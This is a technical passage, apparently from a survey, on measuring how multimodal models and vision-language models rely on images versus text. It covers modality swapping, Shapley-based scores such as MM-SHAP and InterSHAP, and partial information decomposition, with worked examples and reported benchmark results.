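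Permutation avoids strange fillers because it uses only real pictures and captions, but it can still pair them strangely. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) describes permuted tables that contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), such points make permutation overstate the importance of correlated inputs. Its example has two closely correlated variables, only one of which affects the outcome. Permuting the variable that has no effect moves many points far from the training data, where the model predicts poorly. Similarly, when a caption about an exam is paired with a photograph of a skunk, the output may reflect how the network extrapolates more than how much it usually relies on pictures.

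### Swapping within a class and between classes

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) show in *SHAPE* that randomly permuting one modality across a whole dataset makes it statistically independent of the other modality and of the label. Some replacements still come from samples with the same label and others from samples with a different label. These two kinds have opposite effects, which a single average hides, so Hu and colleagues compute separate scores for in-class and out-class permutation.

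The difference is large on B-T4SA, a set of tweets with text, images and three sentiment labels. For a model that joins the two modalities at the input, randomly permuting the text removed 65.0% of the model's accuracy. Swapping in text from a tweet with the same sentiment made almost no difference (−0.04%), while text from a tweet with a different sentiment removed 97.3%. The model relies almost entirely on the text. The three labels are equally common, so two thirds of the random draws have a different label, and two thirds of 97.3 is about 65. With two equally common labels, the same behaviour would give a loss of about 49%, so the loss from random permutation depends on the number of labels as well as on the model.

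In-class swaps also show when a label depends on how the inputs fit together. Hu and colleagues tested this on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the two sentences as two modalities. Replacing the second sentence with one from a pair with the same label reduced accuracy by 42.4%, compared with 68.5% when the replacement came from a pair with a different label. For memes, in-class swaps would separate case D from cases A to C. A picture from another hateful meme rarely fits the caption about smell, so the swap usually removes the insult, but a slur in the caption remains a slur with any picture.

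A swap can make the original label wrong. If roses replace the skunk in a hateful meme, the meme becomes harmless, and a classifier that answers "harmless" counts as wrong because the score still uses the label "hateful". This is acceptable for measuring reliance, since the answer did change with the picture, but the lost accuracy is not a failure of the model.

### When a right answer is only a guess

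A model that guesses at random among k options is right 1/k of the time, even without the image. Suppose that the text settles the answer for 10 of 100 four-option questions and the model guesses on the other 90. Without the image, it will get about 32 right, but the text contained the answer for only 10 of them. With two options it would get 55 right, and the text would have been sufficient for fewer than one in five of those.

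Repeating the draw makes it less likely that a model guesses right every time by chance. With eight draws, as in *MMGist*, the probability is about 1 in 65,000 with four options and 1 in 256 with two. The perceptual score uses five permutations, so it is noisier. If a two-label model guesses evenly whenever the picture is wrong, a case D sample should score 0.5, but about 1 in 32 such samples will score 0 because all five guesses are right.

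Repeating a question helps separate guesses from knowledge only if the guesses vary. A model with a fixed preference gives the same answer every time, so if that answer is right, the model appears to know it. LLaVA-Med-7B, which Lotfinia and colleagues tested, answered "Yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. This scores 100% on the part of their data in which every finding was present. Shuffling the answer options, or asking the same question about a sample whose correct answer is the opposite, exposes this preference.

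Label probabilities give more information than a count of right and wrong answers. If a model without the image gives the right option among four a probability of 0.26, a single run shows that it is close to guessing. A probability of 0.9 suggests that the text is informative, unless the model gives that option 0.9 on every sample. But VLMs can be badly overconfident without images. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.42 for LLaVA and 0.20 for Vicuna on the exams Kim and colleagues used.

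Some models also give different answers to identical inputs. VLMs that run on a company's servers can do this even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make answers repeatable. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* therefore takes the rate at which a model's answers change with a blank image and subtracts the rate at which they change with an identical image. One model repeated its answer on only 21% of identical images, so it disagreed with itself on 79%. If its answers had changed on 80% of blank images, the uncorrected rate would have suggested heavy reliance on the image, even though almost all of the change would have been noise.

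### Measuring the change in the output

All of the scores that count right answers have trouble with cases E and F. A measure that compares outputs without reference to the label does not. In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei and colleagues compute the distance between the logits with and without a modality. If z(c) is the logit for label c from both inputs, t(c) the logit with the image dropped and v(c) the logit with the text dropped,

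d(image) = Σ꜀ |z(c) − t(c)|

d(text) = Σ꜀ |z(c) − v(c)|

They then scale the two distances to sum to 2, so that a weight of 1 for each means equal dependence:

weight(image) = 2 × d(image) / (d(image) + d(text))

Suppose a classifier adds the logits from text and image. For one meme and the labels "hateful" and "harmless", the text gives (2, −1) and the image gives (−0.5, 0.5), so the joint logits are (1.5, −0.5) and the output is "hateful". Dropping the image changes the logits by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and dropping the text changes them by 2 + 1 = 3. The weights are 0.5 for the image and 1.5 for the text, whether the meme is actually hateful (case A) or harmless (case E).

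The distance d may partly reflect changes that don't affect the output, because adding the same constant to every logit alters d but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scaling also discards the size of the change, so distances of 0.1 and 0.1 give the same weights as distances of 5 and 5, and a C and a D can both get weights of 1 and 1. Reporting the unscaled distances, preferably between probabilities or between differences of logits, would avoid most of these problems.

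On the emotion clips of CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues found a weight of 1.6 for sound and 0.4 for images. They also train the classifier to predict from single modalities, so it is used to inputs with a modality missing. The weights stayed the same however much noise they added to the images, so in this case the weights seem to describe the network more than the individual clip. They acknowledge that their method addresses bias at the level of modalities, not samples.

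Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues show that counting changed answers can miss much of an image's effect on a model. In 44,786 trials, they swapped the X-ray given to MedGemma-27B, kept the report and question the same, and recorded the margin, log p(yes) − log p(no). The answer changed in 4.7% of trials, but the margin moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2%. The clearest example is questions about support devices such as tubes. Without a report, the model answered "yes" to these on nearly every trial and no swap changed its answer, but the margin moved by 1.57 on average.

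If the text contributes a margin of 3 and the image 2, the total is 5 and the probability of the chosen label is 99%. Replacing the image with one that contributes −2 lowers the total to 1 and the probability to 73%. The answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers would put the model's reliance on the image at zero.

### Selective Modality Shifting

Swapping one modality between patients with opposite labels has become a common way to test medical VLMs. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, call their version Selective Modality Shifting. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray, they replace either the X-ray or the report with that of a patient whose X-ray is normal, keep the other, and compare the model's answer with the original label. With two labels, this swap is out-class permutation.

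Researchers tested four general-purpose and two medical vision-language models, without extra training for the tasks, on 10,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, labeled normal or abnormal, and 2,000 eye scans from FairVLMed, labeled glaucoma or healthy. Swapping the text reduced performance far more than swapping the image. On the X-rays, Qwen-2 VL and LLaVA 1.5 each had a negative flip rate (the share of samples on which a right answer turns into a wrong one) above 0.60 after a text swap. Image swaps had little effect. When misleading text led to wrong answers, the models also became overconfident. Med-LLaVA, a medical model, had a smaller gap between text and image swaps.

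The same group published a follow-up on 1,000 X-rays, half of them abnormal, with eight VLMs, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, report these accuracies:

| Model | Original pair | Opposite text | Opposite image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
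| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| MedGemma | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

A model that read only the text would be right on about 83% of the original pairs. It would be right on about 17% of the pairs with opposite text, because each swapped report points to the opposite label. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro match that prediction almost exactly. MedGemma scored 0.28 against a predicted 0.19, so it probably used the X-rays somewhat more. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.67 from the image alone, but its ability to read the X-rays barely showed when a report was present. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

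The accuracies are safer to use than the follow-up's negative flip rates, which it defines as the share of initially right answers that turn wrong. GPT-5's accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78% of its right answers must have turned wrong, but the reported rate is 62%.

These results show which modality determines the prediction when the two conflict, but it is less clear that the models were at fault. MIMIC-CXR's labels come from software that reads the reports, so the report nearly always contains the answer. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out that a report is an expert's reading of the image, and that deferring to an accurate report may be rational. An opposite-label swap also creates a contradiction that ordinary samples may never contain. In the example with margins of 3 and 2, the text would determine the prediction in every conflict, even though the image supplied two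 fifths of the evidence in the original pair.

An opposite-label swap alone doesn't show whether a model changed its answer because the evidence changed or only because the picture did. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also swap in an X-ray with the same label. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap and 25.7% after a same-label swap, so the label accounts for 22.7 percentage points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so its answers varied with the picture but showed no detectable response to the label. A model that always gives the same answer has a difference of zero, so this measure does not mistake a fixed preference for use of the image.

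In the ModaLens trials, MedGemma-27B's few changed answers also did not track the label of the swapped-in image. When the model had the report, its answer changed in 4.3% of the trials where the swap altered the label of the finding in question, and in 4.8% of those where it did not. For an individual sample, the most convincing sign that a model relies on the image is an answer that stays the same across several same-label images and changes across several opposite-label ones.

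## Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Removing a modality shows what it adds when the other is already present. In case C, where either modality is enough, neither adds anything to the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players, also includes what each modality achieves on its own.

### Two players, two orders

A cooperative game consists of players and a value function v, which gives the payoff for every group of players, or coalition. Here the players are the image and the text, so v has four values: v(none), v(image), v(text) and v(both). The payoff can be the probability of a label, a margin, or a score for correctness.

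Let the players join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders. Two players can join in two orders, so

φ(image) = ½ [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)]

φ(text) = ½ [v(text) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(image)]

Suppose a classifier gives "hateful" a probability of 0.5 with no input, 0.6 with only the image, 0.8 with only the text and 0.95 with both. The image adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.125. The text adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.325. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.95.

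Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four of these properties: the values add up to the total payoff (efficiency), players with equal contributions get equal values (symmetry), a player that never changes the payoff gets zero (dummy), and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each (additivity). These properties guarantee a fair division of v, but not that v measures the right thing.

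With only two players, subtracting one formula from the other gives a simple result:

φ(image) − φ(text) = v(image) − v(text)

The joint payoff cancels out when one Shapley value is subtracted from the other, so which modality gets more credit depends only on the two single-modality runs. Anything the combination adds is split equally between text and image. In the example, the Shapley values differ by 0.2, which is the difference between the single-modality payoffs of 0.8 and 0.6.

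### A payoff for right answers

To score individual samples such as the two motorcycling clips, Wei and colleagues chose a payoff based on correctness. If the model predicts the right label from a coalition, v is the number of modalities in it, and otherwise v is 0. When the joint prediction is right, the two values add up to 2, so a value of 1 is an equal share. For the six cases this gives:

| Case | v(image) | v(text) | v(both) | Image value | Text value |
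|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a slur over a neutral photograph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B: a doctored picture, ordinary caption | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C: a doctored picture, impossible headline | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D: the skunk meme | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E: a doctored picture, misleading caption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| F: a seamless fake, plausible caption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

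In case E, for instance, the text adds 0 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is −0.5.

Lin and colleagues use the same payoff to label samples as uni-image, uni-text or modality-balanced, depending on which modality's Shapley value is larger. Redundant samples (C), synergistic samples (D) and total failures (F) all count as balanced because their two values are equal. C and D have identical values. F has different ones, but the labels lose that information because they depend only on which value is larger. If a sample is classified correctly from either modality alone but incorrectly by the joint model, both values are 0, so this fusion defect is also labeled balanced.

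Case E is more misleading. The caption decided the output, yet the sample counts as image-leaning because only the image led to the right label. The score measures each input's contribution to correctness rather than the model's reliance on it, so a classifier that follows the caption equally in both cases is labelled text-leaning in A and image-leaning in E.

Using the margin of the chosen label as the payoff v fixes this. In the additive classifier from the previous section, the text contributed a margin of 3 towards the chosen label and the image contributed −1. With this payoff, the Shapley values are 3 for the text and −1 for the image, whether the meme is an A or an E.

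Counting modalities in the payoff also gives the neutral photograph in case A a value of 0.5, a quarter of the credit, although it doesn't change any prediction from wrong to right. It gets this credit because adding the photograph to the slur raises the payoff from 1 to 2. If v were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the photograph would get 0 and the slur 1.

The two groups also obtain their predictions differently. Wei and colleagues run one model and replace the missing modality with zeros, so their values describe that model. Lin and colleagues fine-tune three separate detectors, one for images, one for text and one for both, so their values reflect what three different networks can extract from a sample. A weak image detector will therefore make the data look text-biased. The subtraction above implies that the image-text detector cannot affect the label. When they replaced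 only that detector, agreement with human annotators stayed the same on MMFakeBench, as expected, but changed by three percentage points on Fakeddit, which their published formula can't explain.

### Resampling the weaker modality

Wei and colleagues also use the values to change training. After a few ordinary epochs, they compute both values for every training sample at the start of each epoch. If a modality's value is below 1, they add copies of the sample with the other modality set to zero, and they add more copies the further the value is below 1. These copies give the weaker modality's encoder an error signal that the stronger modality cannot reduce. To reduce computation, another version computes the values for only 20% of the training samples and resamples whichever modality is weaker on average.

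They tested this on Kinetics-Sounds, UCF-101 (human actions, with video frames and optical flow as the two modalities) and MM-Debiased, an audio-visual set they built so that neither modality dominates on average. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF-101 | MM-Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 62.30 | 81.15 | 83.22 |
| OGM-GE | 63.30 | 81.54 | 83.08 |
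| Gradient-Blending | 66.24 | 83.09 | 84.17 |
| Resampling both modalities at random | 64.69 | 82.56 | – |
| Resampling the stronger modality | 59.03 | 80.85 | – |
| Resampling the modality weaker on average | 66.65 | 83.46 | 84.31 |
| Resampling the weaker modality of each sample | 66.92 | 83.52 | 84.71 |

Resampling at random, without using the values, gives about half of the gain on Kinetics-Sounds and 60% of it on UCF-101. The values help, since resampling the stronger modality makes accuracy worse than ordinary training. But using a separate value for each sample is barely better than using an average. Even on MM-Debiased, where sample-level detail should matter most, the difference is 0.4 points, or about six of the 1,472 test clips. These are all video datasets, so it is uncertain how much an image-text classifier would gain.

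The argument for resampling relies on the assumption that adding a modality never lowers the payoff. This is false in case E, where the text has the largest shortfall and gets the most extra training. A low value can also mean that the input contains no evidence, as with the neutral photograph in case A, and extra training then only encourages memorising. Wei and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They don't expect resampling to make the contributions equal, because in a clip of someone drawing, for example, the picture is naturally more informative than the sound.

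### MM-SHAP

MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), the best-known Shapley measure for images and text, does not depend on whether the model's answers are correct. Parcalabescu and Frank object to scores based on lost accuracy for two reasons. First, a wrong answer usually stays wrong without the image, as in case F, which hides any reliance on the image. The second reason involves image-sentence alignment, the task of deciding whether a caption matches a picture. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model answers "no match". Without the picture it will probably still answer "no match", so the image seems not to matter, although the model had to compare the two.

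MM-SHAP therefore uses the model's output itself as the payoff, for example the probability that the caption matches. Its players are tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its input: words or parts of words, and patches of the image. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, which for most of their samples meant 16.
2. Choose a random coalition of tokens and mask the rest, using a special mask token for words and black for patches.
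3. Run the model and record its output. Repeat this for 2p + 1 coalitions, where p is the number of tokens.
4. Estimate the Shapley value of each token from these outputs.
5. Add up the absolute values within each modality and divide by the total.

The last step gives the text share, which they call T-SHAP:

text share = Σ|φ(text tokens)| / (Σ|φ(text tokens)| + Σ|φ(image patches)|)

If two words have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two patches have values of 0.15 and 0.05, the text share is 0.4/0.6, or 67%, and the image share is 33%. Sampling is necessary because 40 tokens can form about a trillion coalitions. Step 3 uses only 81 of them.

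Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to six early models: LXMERT, CLIP and four variants of ALBEF. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions made wrong by a small change, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for the ALBEF variants. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such models rely mainly on text or images, and these results suggested that the answer depends on the model. It also depends on the task. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% on photographs with matching captions, but 62.8% when the captions were random.

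They agree with earlier work that found LXMERT relies more on images, and disagree with the perceptual score, which had found it relies more on text. But the 41.9% was measured on VALSE and the perceptual score on VQAv2. On VQAv2, MM-SHAP gives LXMERT a text share of 51.5%, so the two measures disagree less than it seems.

LXMERT's accuracy at counting fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the wrong captions contained the small numbers that are common in training data, while its text share stayed at about 47%. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, because the measure is meant to be independent of accuracy. It also means that MM-SHAP alone would not have revealed the shortcut. Because MM-SHAP is a proportion, it doesn't show how much the inputs matter in total. For example, one ALBEF variant, fine-tuned for question answering, called almost every pair a match, including all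 the mismatched ones, and still had a text share of 64%.

### Text shares in vision-language models

VLMs produce answers one token at a time, so Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, compute the Shapley values separately for each output token, scale them so that their absolute values sum to 1, and average over the output. They tested four VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. On VQAv2, the text share for answers was 87% for BakLLaVA, 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3. When the models explained their answers, the share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. Models that reasoned before answering relied on the image more than models that explained afterwards.

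These shares are much higher than those of the early models, but the two aren't directly comparable. A VLM's prompt contains instructions as well as the question, and the instructions count as text. Masking "answer with one word" can change the output drastically without affecting the information the model has about the picture. Answer options have a similar effect. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) separates video, question and answer options, and finds that the options contribute more, and the video less, in larger models built on language models. A model needs the options to answer a multiple-choice question, so their large contribution is weak evidence that it didn't use the video.

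Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, avoid some of this by treating only the question and the image as players and keeping the prompt's instructions and formatting in every coalition.

### Signs and token groups

Taking absolute values can make a modality look important even when its tokens' contributions cancel out. Suppose one word raises the output by 0.4, another lowers it by 0.4, and two image patches raise it by 0.1 each. The text share is 80%, although the text's contributions sum to zero and the image accounts for the entire rise.

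The share also depends on how finely the method divides the input. In an additive model, merging two patches with values of 0.2 and −0.2 gives one patch with a value of 0, which lowers the image share. This is why MM-SHAP tries to give both modalities similar numbers of tokens. Sampling error also affects the share, because a token with a true value of zero will almost always get a nonzero estimate, and its absolute value adds to the total. Errors in signed values tend to cancel when averaged over many samples.

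*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) avoids the grouping problem by calculating the split between modalities from an exact two-player game and ranking individual tokens by a separate method. The game uses the fall in the log-probability of the output when the image, the text or both are masked. If those falls are 0.5, 2 and 3, the image's value is ½(0.5 + 3 − 2) = 0.75, the text's is 2.25, and the image share is 25%. However, a share makes sense only if both values are positive. With a text value of 3 and an image value of −1, the image share would be −50%.

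Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues keep the signs of the Shapley values. They record the VLM's answer probabilities when it receives only the text. A coalition's payoff is how much closer it brings the output to those probabilities than a fully masked input does, measured by KL divergence. A token with a positive value moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. Their score, LPB, is the average value of the text tokens, lowered if the image moves the model away from that answer.

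Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine VLMs on VLind-Bench-LP, which shows pictures that contradict common sense and asks whether a statement about the picture is true. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of samples with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. Much of this gap follows from the benchmark's design, because the text-only answer is usually wrong and, with only two options, a model that stays close to a wrong answer will almost always make an error. On ordinary yes-or-no questions from two other datasets, Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers had a higher LPB than its right ones only about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also warn that a high score is appropriate when the text settles the answer, as with a question about the colour of stop signs.

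### Masking and cost

Every Shapley estimate uses the model's outputs on inputs with parts missing, so the choice of replacement matters as much as it does for removal. It may matter more, because a token-level method runs the model almost entirely on sentences and images with random parts missing.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared six ways of masking on 100 questions for Qwen3-VL-4B. The ranking of samples by LPB hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 against their preferred method, which stops the model from attending to masked tokens. The ranking also stayed nearly the same when the grouping of patches changed from 12 image players to about 71, with rank correlations of about 0.99. But the average LPB for wrong answers was 0.18 with their preferred method and −0.15 with black patches. A sample's rank is therefore fairly reliable, while a label based on the sign of its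 score depends on the masking.

Computing time depends mainly on the number of players. With the two modalities as the only players, each sample needs at most four runs. MM-SHAP's 81 or so runs took 2 seconds per image-caption pair for ALBEF, 3 for CLIP and 15 for LXMERT on an older graphics card. For the later VLMs, Parcalabescu and Frank limited most of their experiments to 100 samples per dataset. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used 1,500 runs per sample as their reference for Qwen3-VL-8B, which took 23 seconds. With 200 runs, which took 3.3 seconds, the LPB scores correlated with the reference at 0.99. The team also trained a small network to predict the Shapley values from the VLM's internal activations. It takes 0.13 seconds and is almost as accurate, but it has to be trained first.

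### Isolating the interaction with InterSHAP

Since the Shapley value splits any joint effect evenly, it cannot show that the skunk meme depends on the combination. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, developed a score called InterSHAP that reports the joint effect separately. It uses the Shapley interaction index, an extension of the Shapley value from 1999. For two modalities it amounts to dividing the change in output into three parts:

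image effect = v(image) − v(none)

text effect = v(text) − v(none)

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

The parts add up to v(both) − v(none). InterSHAP for a sample is the absolute value of the interaction divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts. Hu and colleagues had earlier used the same interaction formula in *SHAPE*, but their payoff was a model's performance over a whole dataset.

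Suppose the probability of the right label for the skunk meme is 0.5 with no input, 0.5 with either modality alone and 0.95 with both. Both single effects are 0, the interaction is 0.45, and InterSHAP is 100%. For a case C sample with probabilities of 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 and nearly 1, in the same order, the interaction is about −0.41, which is negative because the second modality adds almost nothing to the first. InterSHAP uses the absolute value, so the score is 31%.

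Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on synthetic data of 20,000 samples. When one modality determined the label, a function that computed the label exactly scored 0%. When the label depended on whether two hidden bits, one in each modality, differed, such a function scored 99.7%. Trained neural networks scored 0.2% and 98.0% on these two tasks. On data where both modalities carried the same information, a network scored 38.6%, which fits the arithmetic for case C. On data with random labels it scored 57.8%, so a high score doesn't mean the model has learnt anything useful.

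Using probabilities can also produce interactions that the model doesn't have. If a classifier adds a text margin of 3 to an image margin of 3, the probability of its label is 0.95 with either modality alone and 0.998 with both. InterSHAP is again 31%, although the two modalities don't interact in the classifier. Calculated from the margins, it is 0. For this reason, *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the score to the network's raw output. In its worked example, tissue images give an output of 0.4, gene activity gives 0.6 and both give 1.05, so the interaction is 0.05, or 4.8% of the total. The paper reports 2.4%, because it counts half of the interaction as part of the image's effect.

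The distortion is largest for rare labels. If a label starts at a margin of −5 and each modality adds 2.5, its probability rises from 0.007 to 0.08 with one modality and to 0.5 with both, so InterSHAP is 72% even though the model is purely additive. On a dataset of single blood-forming cells, Wenderoth and colleagues' models had InterSHAP scores of only 0.4% to 1.9%, but predictions for the rare cell types seemed to depend largely on interactions between protein and gene data. That may be true, but the probability scale could produce the same pattern.

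For a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each of the three parts over the samples before taking absolute values. This keeps random errors from inflating the score, but it also lets real effects cancel. If half the samples are like the skunk meme and half are like the case C example, the positive and negative interactions nearly cancel, and the dataset's score is under 5%, while the sample-level scores average about 66%. But sample-level scores are noisier. For the exact functions they were 1.8% and 96.9% instead of 0% and 99.7%, which Wenderoth and colleagues attribute to masking errors that average out over a dataset.

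Researchers now use InterSHAP to show that new training methods make models combine their inputs. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that the score rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. *MSCR* reports similar gains for its training term. Because the score counts redundancy as interaction, an increase doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at cases like the skunk.

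Keeping the sign would make the score more informative. *MultiSHAP* (2025) keeps it for every pair of image patch and word. A positive value means the pair is worth more together than apart, and a negative value means conflict or redundancy. The same idea works for whole modalities: if v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an empty input, the interaction is +1 for case D, −1 for C and E, and 0 for A, B and F. The image and text effects then separate cases with the same interaction value. But these three numbers only rearrange the three predictions in the original table of cases, so we can't tell from them whether a right answer from one modality was a lucky guess.

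## Separating shared, unique and joint information

The Shapley value splits credit equally between text and image both when either would be enough alone and when neither works alone. Partial information decomposition (PID) measures these two cases separately, as shared and joint information. Researchers developed PID for whole datasets, and applying it to single samples requires extra assumptions.

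### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. A label that is equally likely to be "hateful" or "harmless" has 1 bit of uncertainty. Captions that always determine the label provide 1 bit of information about it, and captions unrelated to the label provide none. If X₁ is the image, X₂ the text and Y the label, I(X₁;Y) is the information the image provides about the label, and I(X₁,X₂;Y) is what the two provide together. The conditional mutual information, I(X₁;Y|X₂), is what the image adds for someone who already knows the text.

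A single sample has a pointwise value:

i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Suppose a caption raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.5 to 0.8. If the meme is hateful, the caption provides log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. If the meme is harmless, the caption has lowered the probability of the right label from 0.5 to 0.2, so it provides log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits. Weighting the two values by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an average of 0.28 bits. Mutual information is this average taken over a whole dataset, and it is never negative, although the values for single samples can be.

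### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced PID in 2010. It divides the total information into redundancy R, the image's unique information U₁, the text's unique information U₂, and synergy S:

R + U₁ = I(X₁;Y)

R + U₂ = I(X₂;Y)

R + U₁ + U₂ + S = I(X₁,X₂;Y)

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives U₁ + S = I(X₁;Y|X₂), and subtracting the first from the third gives U₂ + S = I(X₂;Y|X₁). *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses the same equations to follow visual information through the layers of a VLM.

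The equations also show that the simpler measures mix unique information with shared or joint information. An image-only baseline measures R + U₁, while removing the image from a complete input measures U₁ + S. With information as the payoff, the image's Shapley value is the average of the two, U₁ + ½(R + S).

Three small datasets show how the quantities behave. Each modality is a single bit, 0 or 1. In the first dataset, both bits equal the label. In the second, the two bits are independent and the label is 1 only if they differ (the exclusive-or rule). The four memes that combine a skunk or roses with one of two captions follow this rule. In the third, the label is 1 only if both bits are 1 (the AND rule).

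| Dataset | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | I(X₁,X₂;Y) | R | U₁ | U₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the copy dataset, each modality alone provides the whole bit, so U₁ + S and U₂ + S are both 0. None of the quantities can be negative, so U₁, U₂ and S are all 0 and R is 1 bit. For exclusive-or, neither modality provides any information alone, so R, U₁ and U₂ are 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

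The equations have more than one solution for the AND dataset, because there are three independent equations and four unknowns. R could be 0, with unique information of 0.31 for each modality and synergy of 0.19. It could also be 0.31, with no unique information and synergy of 0.5. The table gives the second solution, which follows from a definition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014.

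One definition of synergy considers every dataset that keeps the link between each modality and the label but may pair images and texts differently. Synergy is the total information about the label in the real dataset minus the lowest total among these datasets. In the exclusive-or dataset, pairing images and texts at random within each label produces all four combinations equally often under both labels, so the total drops from 1 bit to 0 and the synergy is 1 bit. In the copy dataset, all samples with the same label are identical, so re-pairing changes nothing and the synergy is 0.

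### Estimates for a whole dataset

Liang and colleagues use this definition and search for the re-paired distribution with two estimators. The first, CVX, sorts the features into a limited number of groups and then uses convex optimisation. It works for up to about 100 values per variable. The second, BATCH, trains a neural network on small batches of data to propose new pairings, and repeatedly rescales them to preserve each modality's link with the label. VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images so that the question alone is not enough to answer it. On this dataset, synergy made up 75% of the estimated information.

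Neither estimator labels single samples. The search covers the whole distribution and produces four totals. The pairings it finds include images and texts that never occurred together, so they do not show what a particular real pair contributes.

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the BATCH totals into a contribution from each sample. Fang and colleagues describe these contributions as diagnostics, not as true pointwise versions of the four quantities. The contributions depend on which other samples are in the batch and can be negative, so they are averaged over 50 random batches and negative values are set to zero. Fang and colleagues then use the results to set training weights, tripling the weight of samples where the joint prediction is much more certain than either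 partial one but measured synergy is low, and halving the weight of samples that lean on the text.

### A decomposition for each sample

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, apply the PID equations to the pointwise values:

r + u₁ = i(x₁;y)

r + u₂ = i(x₂;y)

r + u₁ + u₂ + s = i(x₁,x₂;y)

One more rule is again necessary. Shared information should not exceed what either modality provides, but it cannot always be the smaller of the two pointwise values. If one value is negative, the two modalities together could then provide less than one of them alone. Yang and colleagues therefore write each value as the difference between two kinds of surprise, i(x;y) = h(x) − h(x|y). The first, h(x) = −log p(x), is the surprise of the input, which is high for rare inputs. The second, h(x|y) = −log p(x|y), is the surprise that remains once the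 label is known.

Their estimator, LSMI, has five steps:

1. Take three classifiers that predict the label from the image, the text and both, and compute the three pointwise values from their probabilities for the right label.
2. Train a small density model on each modality to estimate h(x₁) and h(x₂).
3. Subtract the pointwise values to get h(x₁|y) and h(x₂|y).
4. Compute r = min(h(x₁), h(x₂)) − min(h(x₁|y), h(x₂|y)).
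5. Solve the three equations for u₁, u₂ and s.

In the copy dataset, each bit has a surprise of 1 before the label is known and 0 afterwards, so every sample has r = 1 and s = 0. In the exclusive-or dataset, the surprise is 1 both before and after, so r = 0 and s = 1.

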